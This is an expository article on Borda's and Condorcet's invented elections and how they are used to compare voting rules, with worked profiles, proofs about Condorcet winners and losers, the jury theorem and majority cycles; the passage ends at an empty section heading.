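# Borda's and Condorcet's counterexamples to voting rules and their influence on how voting rules are compared

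## Voting rules, counterexamples and the Paris Academy of Sciences

Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) and the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794) were French mathematicians whose writings on elections, published in 1784 and 1785, are now considered founding works of voting theory, the study of procedures for turning many people's opinions into one decision. Each invented a small electorate, listed how its members ranked the candidates, and showed that the usual way of counting votes would elect someone even though most of those voters preferred a rival. Each proposed a replacement, and Condorcet then invented another election to argue against Borda's. Invented elections like these are still a standard way to criticise a voting rule.

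When there are two candidates, the one whom more than half the voters prefer should presumably win, but when there are three, there may be no candidate whom more than half put first. According to *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019), the earliest known discussion of this problem is a letter that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger wrote in about 105 CE. The Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a man found dead. Pliny led the senators who wanted acquittal, the largest group but not a majority, and he got the Senate to vote on all three options at once. The leader of the group that wanted execution then had his supporters vote for banishment, which won.

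### Ballots, profiles and rules

For most of the rules discussed here, voters rank every candidate from best to worst on their ballots, without ties. The ballot ABCD ranks A first, B second, C third and D last, and is one of 24 possible rankings of four candidates. A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings in an election. A voting rule takes any profile and returns a winner, or several winners if they tie. Except in discussions of strategic voting, the usual assumption is that voters rank the candidates according to their true preferences.

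*Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Procaccia and Singh, 2026), uses a profile of five voters, small enough to check by hand.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | ABCD |
| 1 | BCDA |
| 1 | CBDA |
| 1 | DBCA |

Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most first places wins. A has two first places and the others have one each. A therefore wins, although three of the five voters put A last.

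A runoff is one common remedy. In plurality with runoff, the method of French presidential elections, a candidate with more than half the first places wins outright, and otherwise the top two meet in a second vote. In this profile B, C and D tie for second place, so a tie-break has to pick A's opponent, but A loses to any of them by 3 votes to 2. Instant-runoff voting uses the same ballots in every round, each time removing the candidate with the fewest first places and passing that candidate's ballots to the next remaining name on them. Procaccia and Singh break ties alphabetically, which removes B, then D, and leaves C to beat A. If the tie-break had removed C or D first, B would have won.

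A pairwise comparison counts how many voters rank one candidate above another, ignoring the other candidates. B beats A by 3 to 2 and both C and D by 4 to 1, which makes B the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other. A loses all three comparisons by 3 to 2, which makes A the Condorcet loser, the candidate who loses to every other. Some profiles contain neither, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

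A scoring rule gives fixed points for each place on a ballot, never more for a lower place than for a higher one, and elects the candidate with the highest total. Plurality is a scoring rule, and with four candidates its points are 1, 0, 0, 0. The Borda count is the scoring rule whose points fall by the same amount from each place to the next, such as 3, 2, 1, 0.

| Candidate | First places | Pairwise comparisons won | Borda points |
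|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule elect B. But the Borda count ranks A above D, even though three of the five voters prefer D to A.

### What a counterexample proves

To criticise a voting rule with an example, one first needs a requirement, meaning a property that the rule should have on every profile. "Never elect a Condorcet loser" is a requirement, and the five ballots above prove that plurality violates it. Because the requirement covers every possible profile, one counterexample is enough, even if the voters are invented and no real electorate ever voted that way.

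Proving that a rule satisfies a requirement takes a general argument, because it is impossible to check every profile. Five voters can rank four candidates in 24⁵, or 7,962,624, ways, counting who cast which ballot, and the number of voters has no upper limit. Procaccia and Singh give a short proof for a rule that goes back to the thirteenth-century Majorcan theologian Ramon Llull, under which a candidate gets one point for each pairwise comparison won or tied. If there are *m* candidates, a Condorcet winner wins every comparison and so has *m* − 1 points. Every other candidate loses to the Condorcet winner and so has at most *m* − 2. The Condorcet winner therefore has the highest score in any profile that has one, whatever the number of voters.

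The Borda count's success with the five voters carries no such guarantee. Procaccia and Singh also give a profile of 100 voters and five candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | ABCDE |
| 16 | BDCEA |
| 3 | CDBAE |
| 8 | CEBDA |
| 18 | DECBA |
| 22 | ECBDA |

Plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B, and instant-runoff voting elects D. C is the Condorcet winner. Plurality with runoff elects E, because A and E have the most first places and E wins the second vote by 64 to 36. None of these results depends on a tie-break, so this profile is better evidence against instant-runoff voting than the five-voter profile, where C's victory depended on an alphabetical tie-break.

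Five different winners from one set of ballots show that the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is at fault. For anyone who requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner, the ballots are a counterexample to four rules, including the Borda count. A supporter of the Borda count can accept the arithmetic and reject the requirement. C, the Condorcet winner, beats B by only 51 to 49. B beats D by 79 to 21, while C beats D by 66 to 34, and B's larger margin there more than makes up for its weaker showing against E. B ends with 247 Borda points and C with 244. The two sides disagree about whether a one-on-one victory by two votes should override everything else on the ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the question as unsettled, with Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett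 among those who would elect the Borda winner.

So the force of a counterexample depends a good deal on how hard it is to reject the requirement that the rule violates. The case against plurality is strong because few people would want a rule to elect a candidate who loses head-to-head to every other candidate. Someone who still wants to keep plurality will probably argue that the ballot is simple or that such profiles are rare. Rarity is a fair point, and an invented profile cannot answer it, because the example proves that a failure can happen but does not show how often it does.

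### Elections at the Academy

Borda and Condorcet both belonged to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, whose members voted on whom to admit. These elections had long been difficult. Barnett's *The French Connection* recounts that the Academy was appointing commissions on the problem of reaching majority consensus as early as 1699. In the decades before the Revolution, the members voted to produce a ranked list of candidates for the King, who usually followed it but did not have to. Borda was admitted this way in 1756 and Condorcet in 1769.

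The Academy's summary printed with Borda's paper, *On elections by ballot*, describes the two methods in ordinary use at the time. One was plurality, and the other was to repeat the ballot until a candidate had more than half of the votes, or more than two-thirds. Borda used a counterexample with 21 ballots to challenge plurality and what he called a "generally received opinion" that the candidate with the most votes is necessarily the one the electors prefer.

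Borda was a military engineer and naval officer who worked on projectiles, fluids and navigational instruments, and his duties often took him away from Paris. Condorcet became the Academy's Permanent Secretary in 1776. He was in charge of its official publications and helped to organise its elections, so he had practical as well as mathematical knowledge of voting.

Borda and Condorcet also belonged to opposing camps. Borda sided with the naturalist Buffon and with Jacques Necker, several times Louis XVI's chief minister. Condorcet was the protégé of the mathematician d'Alembert, Buffon's opponent, and a close friend of Turgot, Necker's rival. Elections were part of this quarrel. The governments of the period were trying to set up provincial assemblies to handle taxation and local administration, and Turgot's party wanted the assemblies to have more power to deliberate.

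### The dates of the two works

Borda's memoir appeared in the Academy's volume for 1781, which is dated four years before Condorcet's book, the *Essai* on applying mathematical analysis to majority decisions (1785). The historian Éric Brian examined the Academy's minutes and concluded that "the date of 1781 is a fake" (*Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, 2008).

According to the Academy's minutes, Condorcet announced on 14 July 1784 that he intended to publish a book on decisions by plurality of votes, and he asked for the two referees whose approval he needed. The referees, Bossut and Coulomb, read out their report on 17 July, and Borda read a memoir on elections on 21 July. Condorcet then had the memoir added to the volume in press, although its contents had been settled in April. This was the volume for 1781, because the Academy's proceedings usually ran three years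 late. Borda's memoir came out in 1784, a year before the book that had prompted it.

The referees took only three days, which was quick for a work of this length. The printed *Essai* has a preliminary discourse of 191 pages and a main text of 304. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, calls it one of the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Brian suspects that Condorcet wrote the referees' report himself, because it is so well argued and anyone else had so little time to read the manuscript, but he has no document to prove it.

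In a footnote to his memoir, Borda claimed that he had already presented its ideas to the Academy on 16 June 1770. No historian has found the earlier paper or any trace of it in the archive. Brian still thinks Borda probably said something on the subject around then, because the Academy was discussing its own reform at the end of the 1760s. Condorcet repeated the claim in the printed summary of the memoir, which he wrote as Secretary, but this is weak support. Although he was a member in 1770 and might have remembered, in 1784 he wanted his own book out quickly and had good reason not to dispute Borda's priority.

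Borda's count and Condorcet's pairwise comparisons both had medieval precedents. In *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) date Llull's fullest account of his pairwise rule to between 1274 and 1283. The churchman Nicholas of Cusa proposed what is now called the Borda count in the early 1430s, for electing the Holy Roman Emperor. Nicholas knew one of Llull's texts, and in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, McLean, Lorrey and Colomer believe that he deliberately rejected its method.

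Brian finds no evidence that Borda and Condorcet ever discussed voting rules with each other, although later accounts often present them as parties to a debate and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern dispute to an argument between them. In his view, their works came out together because of the Academy's rivalries and publishing rules, and had very different aims. Borda's nine-page memoir is about the arithmetic of votes and doesn't discuss probability. Condorcet wanted to know how likely a group of fallible voters is to reach a correct decision.

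Their personal relations are also unclear. Duncan Black, the economist who revived interest in both works in the twentieth century, wrote that Borda and Condorcet were lifelong friends. Barnett doubts this because Black's evidence was little more than a cordial letter from Borda about fluid dynamics. In a letter to Turgot, Condorcet used a contemptuous word, *physicaille*, for Borda's kind of science. Turgot died in 1781, so the remark cannot have been about the 1784 memoir.

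Condorcet criticized Borda's method, although in his summary of the memoir he described Borda's observations as "very important and absolutely new". Before sending the *Essai* to the printer, he added a few paragraphs on the method of a "well-known geometer", whom Brian identifies as Borda, and he discussed it at greater length in a 1788 book on provincial assemblies. Brian cites no reply from Borda.

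## Borda's 21 voters and the count by order of merit

Borda opened his memoir with an example of 21 electors and three candidates. Eight electors rank A first. The other 13 rank A last, with 7 putting B first and 6 putting C first. If each elector votes for one candidate, A wins by plurality with 8 votes to B's 7 and C's 6. But either B or C would beat A by 13 votes to 8 in a head-to-head vote. This makes A the Condorcet loser, and Borda concluded that the electors really wanted to exclude A.

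A comes out ahead only because B and C share the 13 other votes almost equally. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. If B or C had withdrawn, the other would have beaten A by 13 to 8 without any elector changing his mind about A. The Melbourne mathematician Edward Nanson, in an 1882 lecture extracted in *Parliamentary boundaries (Ireland)*, made the same point with 12 electors whose votes split 5, 4 and 3. With three candidates and no tie for first place, this can happen with as few as seven electors. If their votes split 3, 2 and 2, A wins by plurality but can lose to B and to C by 4 to 3.

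Borda traced the fault to the ballot, which records only each elector's first choice. An elector who writes only B's name puts B above everyone else but gives no opinion on whether A or C is better, and Borda thought that this opinion should count. He argued that a good form of election has to let electors compare each candidate with every other. He proposed that electors either rank all the candidates, which he called election by order of merit, or vote on each pair of candidates separately, in what he called particular elections. The rankings are enough to work out the pairwise votes.

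The printed summary of the memoir is almost as critical of the other common method of the time, which was to repeat the ballot until someone had a large enough majority. Voters end up choosing among the candidates they think can win, so the method protects them from a bad choice more than it helps them make the best one.

### From places to points

The first version of the example leaves open how A's eight supporters rank B and C, because the argument against A does not need it. Borda filled this in when he came to his own method:

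| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | ABC |
| 7 | ACB |
| 7 | BCA |
| 6 | CBA |

C beats B by 13 to 8 and also beats A. C is therefore the Condorcet winner despite coming last under plurality, although Barnett points out that Borda did not comment on this. The pairwise majorities rank the candidates C, B, A, which reverses the plurality order. A runoff between the top two under plurality, A and B, would have elected B, whom 13 of the 21 electors rank below C.

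To add up rankings, Borda needed to know how much each place is worth. He started from a single ballot, ABC, which shows that the elector puts B between A and C in merit but not where. Borda reasoned that nobody has grounds for placing B nearer to one than to the other, so the steps from C to B and from B to A must count the same. He also assumed that the electors are equals, so a given place is worth the same on every ballot. Let *a* be the merit that goes with last place and *b* the size of one step. Second place is then worth *a* + *b* and first place *a* + 2*b*. With four candidates, by what Borda called the same reasoning, the places are worth *a*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and *a* + 3*b*.

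The values of *a* and *b* do not affect the candidates' order, as long as *b* is positive. Every candidate receives *a* from each of the 21 electors whatever his place, which adds 21*a* to every total. The rest of each total is a multiple of *b*, so changing *b* only widens or narrows the gaps between candidates. Borda set both to 1, which gives 3, 2 and 1 points.

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places | Total |
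|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 13 | 24 + 0 + 13 = 37 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 + 14 + 7 = 42 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 1 | 18 + 28 + 1 = 47 |

C wins because 14 electors put C second, and plurality gives a second place nothing.

### The argument for equal steps

The political scientist Alfred De Grazia objected in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953) that Borda had treated a lack of evidence as a measurement. The ballot ABC gives no reason to think that B is nearer to A than to C, or that B is exactly halfway between them. An elector may well consider A and B almost equal and C hopeless.

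This seems right as a criticism of what Borda inferred from one ballot, but his argument is more plausible as a claim about averages. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later put it that way in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined that each voter has an urn full of balls and expresses each candidate's merit by the number of balls he draws for that candidate. The ballot reveals only the order of these numbers, so Laplace treated every set of numbers that fits the order as equally admissible and took the average. If the first candidate has a given number of balls, the second has on average two-thirds as many and the third has one-third as many, the same proportions as Borda's 3, 2 and 1.

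The argument now depends on treating the possibilities as equally admissible, and Laplace himself gave a case where similar reasoning leads to different points. Borda had ended his memoir by saying that his results apply equally well when an assembly chooses among proposals. Laplace disagreed for proposals that contradict one another. One candidate's merit doesn't reduce another's, but a voter who is sure that exactly one of three propositions is true has a fixed amount of certainty to divide among them. On Laplace's assumptions, the average division gives 11/18 to the proposition ranked first, 5/18 to the second and 2/18 to the third, so the gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third.

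*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) gives a general version. Suppose that each voter's satisfaction with each candidate is an independent random draw from one distribution. The rule with the highest expected total satisfaction is then a scoring rule whose points are the average values of the highest draw, the second highest and so on. With three candidates, any symmetric distribution gives equal steps between the points, because the average of the middle draw is the centre of the distribution. This is probably the best case for Borda's "no reason" argument. With four candidates, symmetry still makes the top and bottom steps equal, but the middle step can differ. A normal distribution (the bell curve), for example, gives steps of about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73. Borda extended his argument to four candidates in one sentence, but the extension needs a stronger assumption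 than symmetry, such as a uniform distribution, where every value in a range is equally likely.

How much the choice of points matters in practice depends on the voters. In the experiments in *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026), points fitted to the distribution of voters' satisfaction often produced substantially higher welfare than the standard sets of points.

De Grazia also complained that a first place loses value relative to a second place as more candidates enter. The step between them does shrink relative to the whole scale. It is half the distance from bottom to top with three candidates, a third with four, and a ninth with ten. An elector who cares only about electing his favourite therefore has less and less influence on the gap between that favourite and his second choice. Comparing the points themselves, 3 to 2 and then 4 to 3, is not very meaningful, because the ratio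 changes with *a*, which Borda left free.

### How far C's victory depends on the points

For Borda's 21 electors, these doubts about equal steps matter surprisingly little. Give 1 point for a first place, *s* points for a second place and none for a third, with *s* anywhere from 0 to 1. Plurality is the case *s* = 0 and the Borda count is the case *s* = 1/2. The totals are

A = 8, B = 7 + 7*s*, C = 6 + 14*s*.

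At *s* = 1/7 all three candidates have exactly 8 points.

| Value of a second place | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 8 | 7 | 6 | A, B, C |
| 1/10 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | A, B, C |
| 1/7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | three-way tie |
| 1/3 (Laplace's points for contradictory propositions) | 8 | 9.3 | 10.7 | C, B, A |
| 1/2 (Borda count) | 8 | 10.5 | 13 | C, B, A |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 20 | C, B, A |

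The order is A, B, C if a second place is worth less than one-seventh of a first place, and C, B, A if it is worth more. Someone who rejects Borda's argument for valuing second place halfway between first and third can therefore still accept his winner. Electing A would require holding that seven second places are worth less than one first place, and it is hard to think of a reason for that except a wish to keep plurality.

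The whole order flips at a single value of *s* only when the ballots are rather special. If all eight of A's supporters had ranked C above B, C would have overtaken B at *s* = 1/9 and A at 2/15, and B would have overtaken A only at 1/6. Between 2/15 and 1/6, C would have won and A would have come second.

### Points as pairwise votes

Borda also reached the same totals through the particular elections. Suppose *y* electors put A first, *x* put A second and *z* put A third. With 3, 2 and 1 points, A's total is 3*y* + 2*x* + *z*. Since *y* + *x* + *z* = *E*, the number of electors, the total is also 2*y* + *x* + *E*. *E* is the same for every candidate, so it can be dropped, which leaves 2*y* + *x*.

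If the same electors vote on A against B, and then on A against C, an elector who puts A first votes for A both times. One who puts A second votes for A once, and one who puts A third never does. A's votes in the two elections therefore also come to 2*y* + *x*, so the points for places and the sum of pairwise votes differ only by the constant *E*.

In the example, A gets 8 votes against B and 8 against C, for a total of 16. B gets 13 against A and 8 against C, for a total of 21. C gets 13 against each, for a total of 26. (Barnett's translation corrects two misprints in Borda's figures here.) Each total is 21 lower than the earlier 37, 42 and 47, so the gaps between the candidates are unchanged.

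Borda asserted that the result holds for more than three candidates but proved it only for three. Nanson noted this in another part of his lecture, *Cases of More than Three Candidates*, and supplied the missing proof there. If there are *m* candidates and last place earns nothing, a candidate ranked *r*th on a ballot gets *m* − *r* points, one for each candidate ranked below him. His total over all the ballots is therefore the sum of his pairwise votes.

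This is a different justification for equal steps, and I would argue a better one is hard to find in the memoir.

Borda's second method counts each elector's preference for one candidate over another as one vote, so it needs no assumption about how far apart the candidates are in merit. Barnett suggests that Borda may have included this method to reassure sceptical readers, since nobody disputes how to count a vote between two candidates.

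The equivalence holds only if each elector's votes are consistent, a condition Borda omitted when he wrote that one can always treat the pairwise results as if they came from rankings. If all 21 electors voted for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, no set of rankings could produce those results. De Grazia doubted the equivalence because elections held one after another would allow deals and campaigning that a single ranked ballot does not. Borda preferred the ranked ballot because it is quicker. The number of pairwise elections needed rises from three with three candidates to 45 with ten.

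B and C each get 13 votes against A, so whichever beats the other has the higher pairwise total. That depends on the second choices of A's eight supporters, which a plurality ballot does not record. Two retellings of the example change only these ballots. In the Academy's summary, which Brian attributes to Condorcet, all eight rank C above B, so C beats B by 14 to 7 instead of 13 to 8. In *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, Doi and Nakamura (2026) have all eight rank B above C, so B wins.

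| Version | A's eight supporters | B against C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy's summary | 8 ACB | 7 to 14 | 16 | 20 | 27 |
| Borda | 1 ABC, 7 ACB | 8 to 13 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
| Doi and Nakamura | 8 ABC | 15 to 6 | 16 | 28 | 19 |

A has 16 points and comes last in every version, so the case against plurality holds despite these changes. However, the changes can affect which candidate replaces A as the winner.

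### Why a Condorcet loser cannot win the Borda count

Borda showed only that his count rejects the Condorcet loser in one election. Nanson proved that it does so in every election, and the result follows quickly from the pairwise totals.

With *E* electors and *m* candidates, each elector's first choice gets *m* − 1 points and the last choice gets none. This is the same as giving a candidate one point each time an elector prefers him to another candidate. Each elector has one preference for each of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so the candidates have *Em*(*m* − 1)/2 points in total, or an average of *E*(*m* − 1)/2 each. A candidate who tied all *m* − 1 of his pairwise comparisons, with *E*/2 votes in each, would have exactly this average.

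A Condorcet loser gets fewer than *E*/2 votes in every comparison, so his total is below the average. Some other candidate must then be above the average, so the Condorcet loser cannot come first. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner gets more than *E*/2 votes in every comparison and finishes above the average. With Borda's 21 electors, the average is 21 points. A has 16, B has 21 and C has 26.

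So the Borda count fixes the fault that Borda found in plurality, for any number of voters and candidates. Its guarantee for a Condorcet winner is weaker, because it ensures only an above-average score, not first place. In an example from *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025), four candidates score 14, 15, 9 and 12 points, an average of 12.5, and the Condorcet winner is the one with 14. In Condorcet's own objection, which uses 81 voters, the Condorcet winner also scores above the average without coming first. Nanson's remedy was to remove every candidate whose score is not above the average, recount the ballots for those who remain, and repeat until one is left. A Condorcet winner is never removed, because their score is above the average in every round.

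No other scoring rule shares the guarantee against Condorcet losers, a result that Doi and Nakamura credit to Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein (1976). With three candidates, two small elections show why. In the first, a second place is worth 0.4 of a first, a little less than Borda's half:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | ABC |
| 6 | ACB |
| 7 | BCA |
| 6 | CBA |

A loses head-to-head to both B and C by 13 votes to 12, but wins on points with 12 to B's 11.8 and C's 11.2. A rule that undervalues second places favours candidates like A, who have many first places and many last places.

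In the second election, a second place is worth 0.6:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | BAC |
| 6 | CAB |
| 1 | BCA |

A loses both comparisons by 7 to 6 and has no first places, but still wins with 7.2 points, against 7 for B and 6.6 for C. This time the rule overvalues second places, and almost every voter ranks A second.

With enough voters, the first pattern works for any value of *s* below one-half, and the second for any value above it. If each 6 is replaced with *k* and the 7 with *k* + 1, A wins the first election when *k*(1 − 2*s*) is greater than 1, and the second when *k*(2*s* − 1) is greater than 1. Neither condition can hold when *s* is exactly one-half. At *s* = 0.499, the first pattern needs 2,005 voters.

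On average, a rule with *s* = 0.499 is safer than plurality. Doi and Nakamura cite calculations for 101 voters in which plurality elects the Condorcet loser, when there is one, with probability 0.047, compared with 0.001 for a rule with *s* = 0.4. But they also prove that no scoring rule except Borda's is safer than another on every profile, because for any two of the others, each elects a Condorcet loser on some profile where the other does not. This gives Borda's equal steps a special status that does not depend on degrees of merit.

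### When plurality can be trusted

Plurality, the ordinary method, can elect the wrong candidate, but no set of rankings could overturn a large enough lead. Borda ended by asking how large that lead must be.

Let A have *y* first places and let B, the runner-up, have *z*. The worst case for A is that every elector who does not put A first puts A last, and every elector who does not put B first puts B second. With *m* − 1 points for first place and none for last, A then has (*m* − 1)*y* points. B has (*m* − 1)*z* points from first places and (*m* − 2)(*E* − *z*) from second places, which add up to *z* + (*m* − 2)*E*. A is certain to be ahead of B if

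(*m* − 1)*y* > *z* + (*m* − 2)*E*.

The condition is hardest to meet when B has all the first places that A lacks, so that *z* = *E* − *y*. Substituting this and collecting terms gives *my* > (*m* − 1)*E*, or

*y* > *E*(*m* − 1)/*m*.

To be sure of winning the count by order of merit, candidate A needs more than half of the first places when there are two candidates, more than two-thirds when there are three, and more than three-quarters when there are four. With two candidates, plurality therefore always elects the same candidate as the count by order of merit. With 21 electors and three candidates, A needs 15 first places to be sure of winning. If 14 electors vote ABC and 7 vote BCA, A and B tie on 28 points, with two points for each first place and one for each second.

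If there are at least as many candidates as electors, the threshold is at least *E* − 1, and only a unanimous vote is enough. Borda called this result extraordinary and thought it might justify the practice of "a nation of the North" in electing its king. The Academy's summary identifies the country as Poland, whose laws required unanimity and allowed any Polish noble to be elected, so there were at least as many possible candidates as electors. Its author found the coincidence curious but doubted that the lawmakers had any such calculation in mind.

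The threshold is a good deal stricter than the one that Condorcet and Nanson accepted. Both thought plurality safe as soon as a candidate has more than half of the first places, because such a candidate beats every rival in pairwise comparison. Borda asked for more because he took his own count as the measure of what the electors want, and that count can reject a candidate whom most of them put first. Barnett gives students an election with 26 voters to test this:

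| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 14 | ABCD |
| 8 | BDCA |
| 4 | DACB |

A is the first choice of 14 of the 26 voters. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place, A has 76 points and B has 78, so B wins the Borda count. By Borda's threshold, A would have needed 20 first places to be certain of winning.

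## Condorcet's 60 voters, the pairwise rule and the majority cycle

Condorcet, like Borda, objected that voters in ordinary elections name a favourite and give no opinion on the rest. His first example in the *Essai* has 60 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | ACB |
| 19 | BCA |
| 16 | CBA |
| 2 | CAB |

A wins under plurality with 23 first places to B's 19 and C's 18. In pairwise comparison, C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, and B beats A by 35 to 25. C is therefore the Condorcet winner and A the Condorcet loser. In Barnett's translation, Condorcet remarks that the candidate the majority really prefers has the fewest votes, and that A, who has the most, is the furthest from what the majority wants.

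Borda's example with 21 electors had already shown this, but while Borda went on to add up points, Condorcet treated the comparisons as propositions that voters accept or reject. A majority accepts each of the propositions "C is better than A" and "C is better than B", and for him these two together are a vote for C. He used the vote totals only to see which side of each proposition had more support, so C's victory over B would have counted just as much at 31 to 29. The Borda count also elects C on these ballots, with 78 points to B's 54 and A's 48.

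A runoff elects B, although 41 of the 60 voters prefer C to B. C is eliminated with 18 first places, 16 of C's ballots pass to B and 2 to A, and B beats A by 35 to 25. Plurality, the runoff and the pairwise rule thus elect three different candidates, A, B and C respectively. The runoff result would also change if a single BCA voter put C first, because B would then be eliminated and C would beat A by 37 to 23.

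Condorcet discussed elimination again in his 1788 book on provincial assemblies, but only to condemn it, as Nanson later noted. Condorcet wrote that with more than three candidates, the majority's true choice may get no votes in the first round. Suppose 20 voters rank A first, 20 rank B first and 20 rank C first, and all 60 rank D second. D beats each of the others by 40 to 20, but instant-runoff voting eliminates D in the first round. This cannot happen with only three candidates, because if one has no first places, one of the others has at least half of them and cannot lose to the one with none.

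### Majorities as evidence

Condorcet wrote about propositions because he thought that a statement such as "C is better than A" is true or false, much as a defendant is guilty or innocent. For him, the best candidate was the one who would best serve the common good. On this view, a vote is a judgement that may be mistaken. According to Urken, Condorcet held that a person has good reason to accept a collective decision only if it is more likely to be right than that person's own judgement.

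The jury theorem, which goes back to the *Essai*, gives conditions under which this holds for a choice between two options. Suppose every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one-half, and the voters judge independently. If the number of voters is odd and at least three, the majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

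Suppose three voters are each independently right with probability *p* = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to 0.683 with five voters and about 0.98 with 101.

When *p* is above one-half, adding two voters to an odd group makes its majority more likely to be right. The new voters can change the result only if the group was split by one vote and both of them side with the minority. Such a change is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to correct a mistaken majority as to overturn a correct one. With *p* = 0.6, going from one voter to three has a 0.144 probability of correcting a wrong result and a 0.096 probability of overturning a right one, so the probability of a correct majority rises by 0.048, from 0.6 to 0.648. If *p* is below one-half,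 adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a large assembly of voters with *p* = 0.4 is almost certain to be wrong.

Condorcet assumed in much of his analysis that voters are equally perceptive, act in good faith and do not influence one another. He knew this was optimistic. Urken points to the fourth part of the *Essai*, which deals with voters who differ in competence, sway one another or vote in bad faith. It also discusses the practice of counting relatives' votes as one. Influence is probably the most serious of these difficulties, because 101 voters who all repeat one colleague's opinion are no more reliable than that colleague.

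The size of a majority matters too. If the two sides of a question are equally likely beforehand, and *h* voters support one side and *k* the other, the odds that the first side is right are

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*h* − *k*) to 1.

For a given *p*, the odds depend only on the difference between *h* and *k*. With *p* = 0.6, the three majorities in Condorcet's next example give odds of about 11 to 1 (for 33 to 27), about 58 to 1 (for 35 to 25) and nearly 17,000 to 1 (for 42 to 18).

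### The second election

Condorcet kept the first places at 23, 19 and 18 and changed only what comes below them.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | ABC |
| 17 | BCA |
| 2 | BAC |
| 10 | CAB |
| 8 | CBA |

Of the 60 voters, 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. These results form a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality voting would give the same counts in this election as in the previous one, where C beat both A and B.

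No individual voter is inconsistent. The ABC voters agree with the majority on A over B and B over C, but not on C over A. The BCA voters agree with it on B over C and C over A, and the CAB voters on C over A and A over B. The other ten voters agree with one majority each. Each majority is a different set of voters, so all three opinions can prevail without anyone holding all three. Three voters with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB are enough to produce a cycle, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later used the example in this form.

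Whichever candidate wins, a majority of voters prefers another. If the assembly votes between two candidates and then between the winner and the third, the candidate left out of the first vote always wins.

Condorcet also counted the possible results. Three candidates make three pairs, which majorities can decide in 2³ = 8 ways. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles. (The passage that Barnett translates gives 8 as the number without a contradiction, which must be a slip for 6.) With four candidates, 24 of the 64 possible results are rankings, and with five, 120 of 1,024 are. These are counts of logical possibilities and don't measure how often voters actually produce cycles.

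Some contradictory results still have a clear winner. In one of Condorcet's four-candidate examples, which Barnett includes in her classroom edition, A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The cycle leaves second place undecided but does not affect A's win.

Modern textbooks call the cycle Condorcet's paradox. Urken notes that Condorcet regarded it as an "effect" of voting and, like the historian Keith Baker before him, thinks it concerned Condorcet only because it could prevent a correct choice. If there is a true order of merit, at least one of the three majorities must be wrong. Condorcet wrote that such contradictions always indicate uncertainty in the voters' opinions.

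Condorcet gave two conditions, either of which rules out a cycle. The first is that one candidate has more than half of the first places. The second is that the assembly accepts a proposition only if it has a "plurality of one third", which seems to mean a lead of more than a third of the votes. With 60 voters, a proposition would then need more than 40 votes. A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three propositions in a cycle, so the three can receive at most 120 votes in total, too few for each to have more than 40. In Condorcet's example they receive 110, and only B over C would pass.

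The second condition works for three candidates but not for four. If 60 voters split evenly among the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, all by 45 to 15. Even when a high threshold works, the assembly may accept too few propositions to elect anyone. Condorcet warned that a procedure that makes decisions almost impossible helps perpetuate abuses and bad laws.

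### Dropping the weakest majority

If the assembly has to elect someone, Condorcet advised taking the propositions in order of their majorities, largest first, and stopping as soon as they give a result. B over C comes first, with 42 votes, then C over A, with 35. Together they give the ranking BCA, so B wins despite the majority of 33 to 27 for A over B. Condorcet therefore uses the vote totals to decide this election, although he ignored them when the majorities agreed.

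Plurality would have elected A, and so would a runoff, in which A beats B. The Borda count elects B with 69 points, followed by A with 58 and C with 53. Barnett notes that undergraduate courses usually teach Condorcet's method without this remedy and simply count how many comparisons each candidate wins. On these ballots, that count gives a three-way tie.

If B is elected, A's supporters can object that 33 of the 60 voters prefer A to B. But electing A or C would go against a larger majority, since B loses to A by only 6 votes, while A loses to C by 10 and C loses to B by 24. Condorcet wrote that his remedy leads to "a lesser injustice" between the candidates compared two by two. This defence doesn't depend on there being a correct answer.

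In Condorcet's main argument, the vote of 33 to 27 for A over B is, taken alone, decent evidence that A is better. But the majorities for B over C and for C over A are stronger evidence, and if B is better than C and C is better than A, then B must be better than A.

### Four or more candidates

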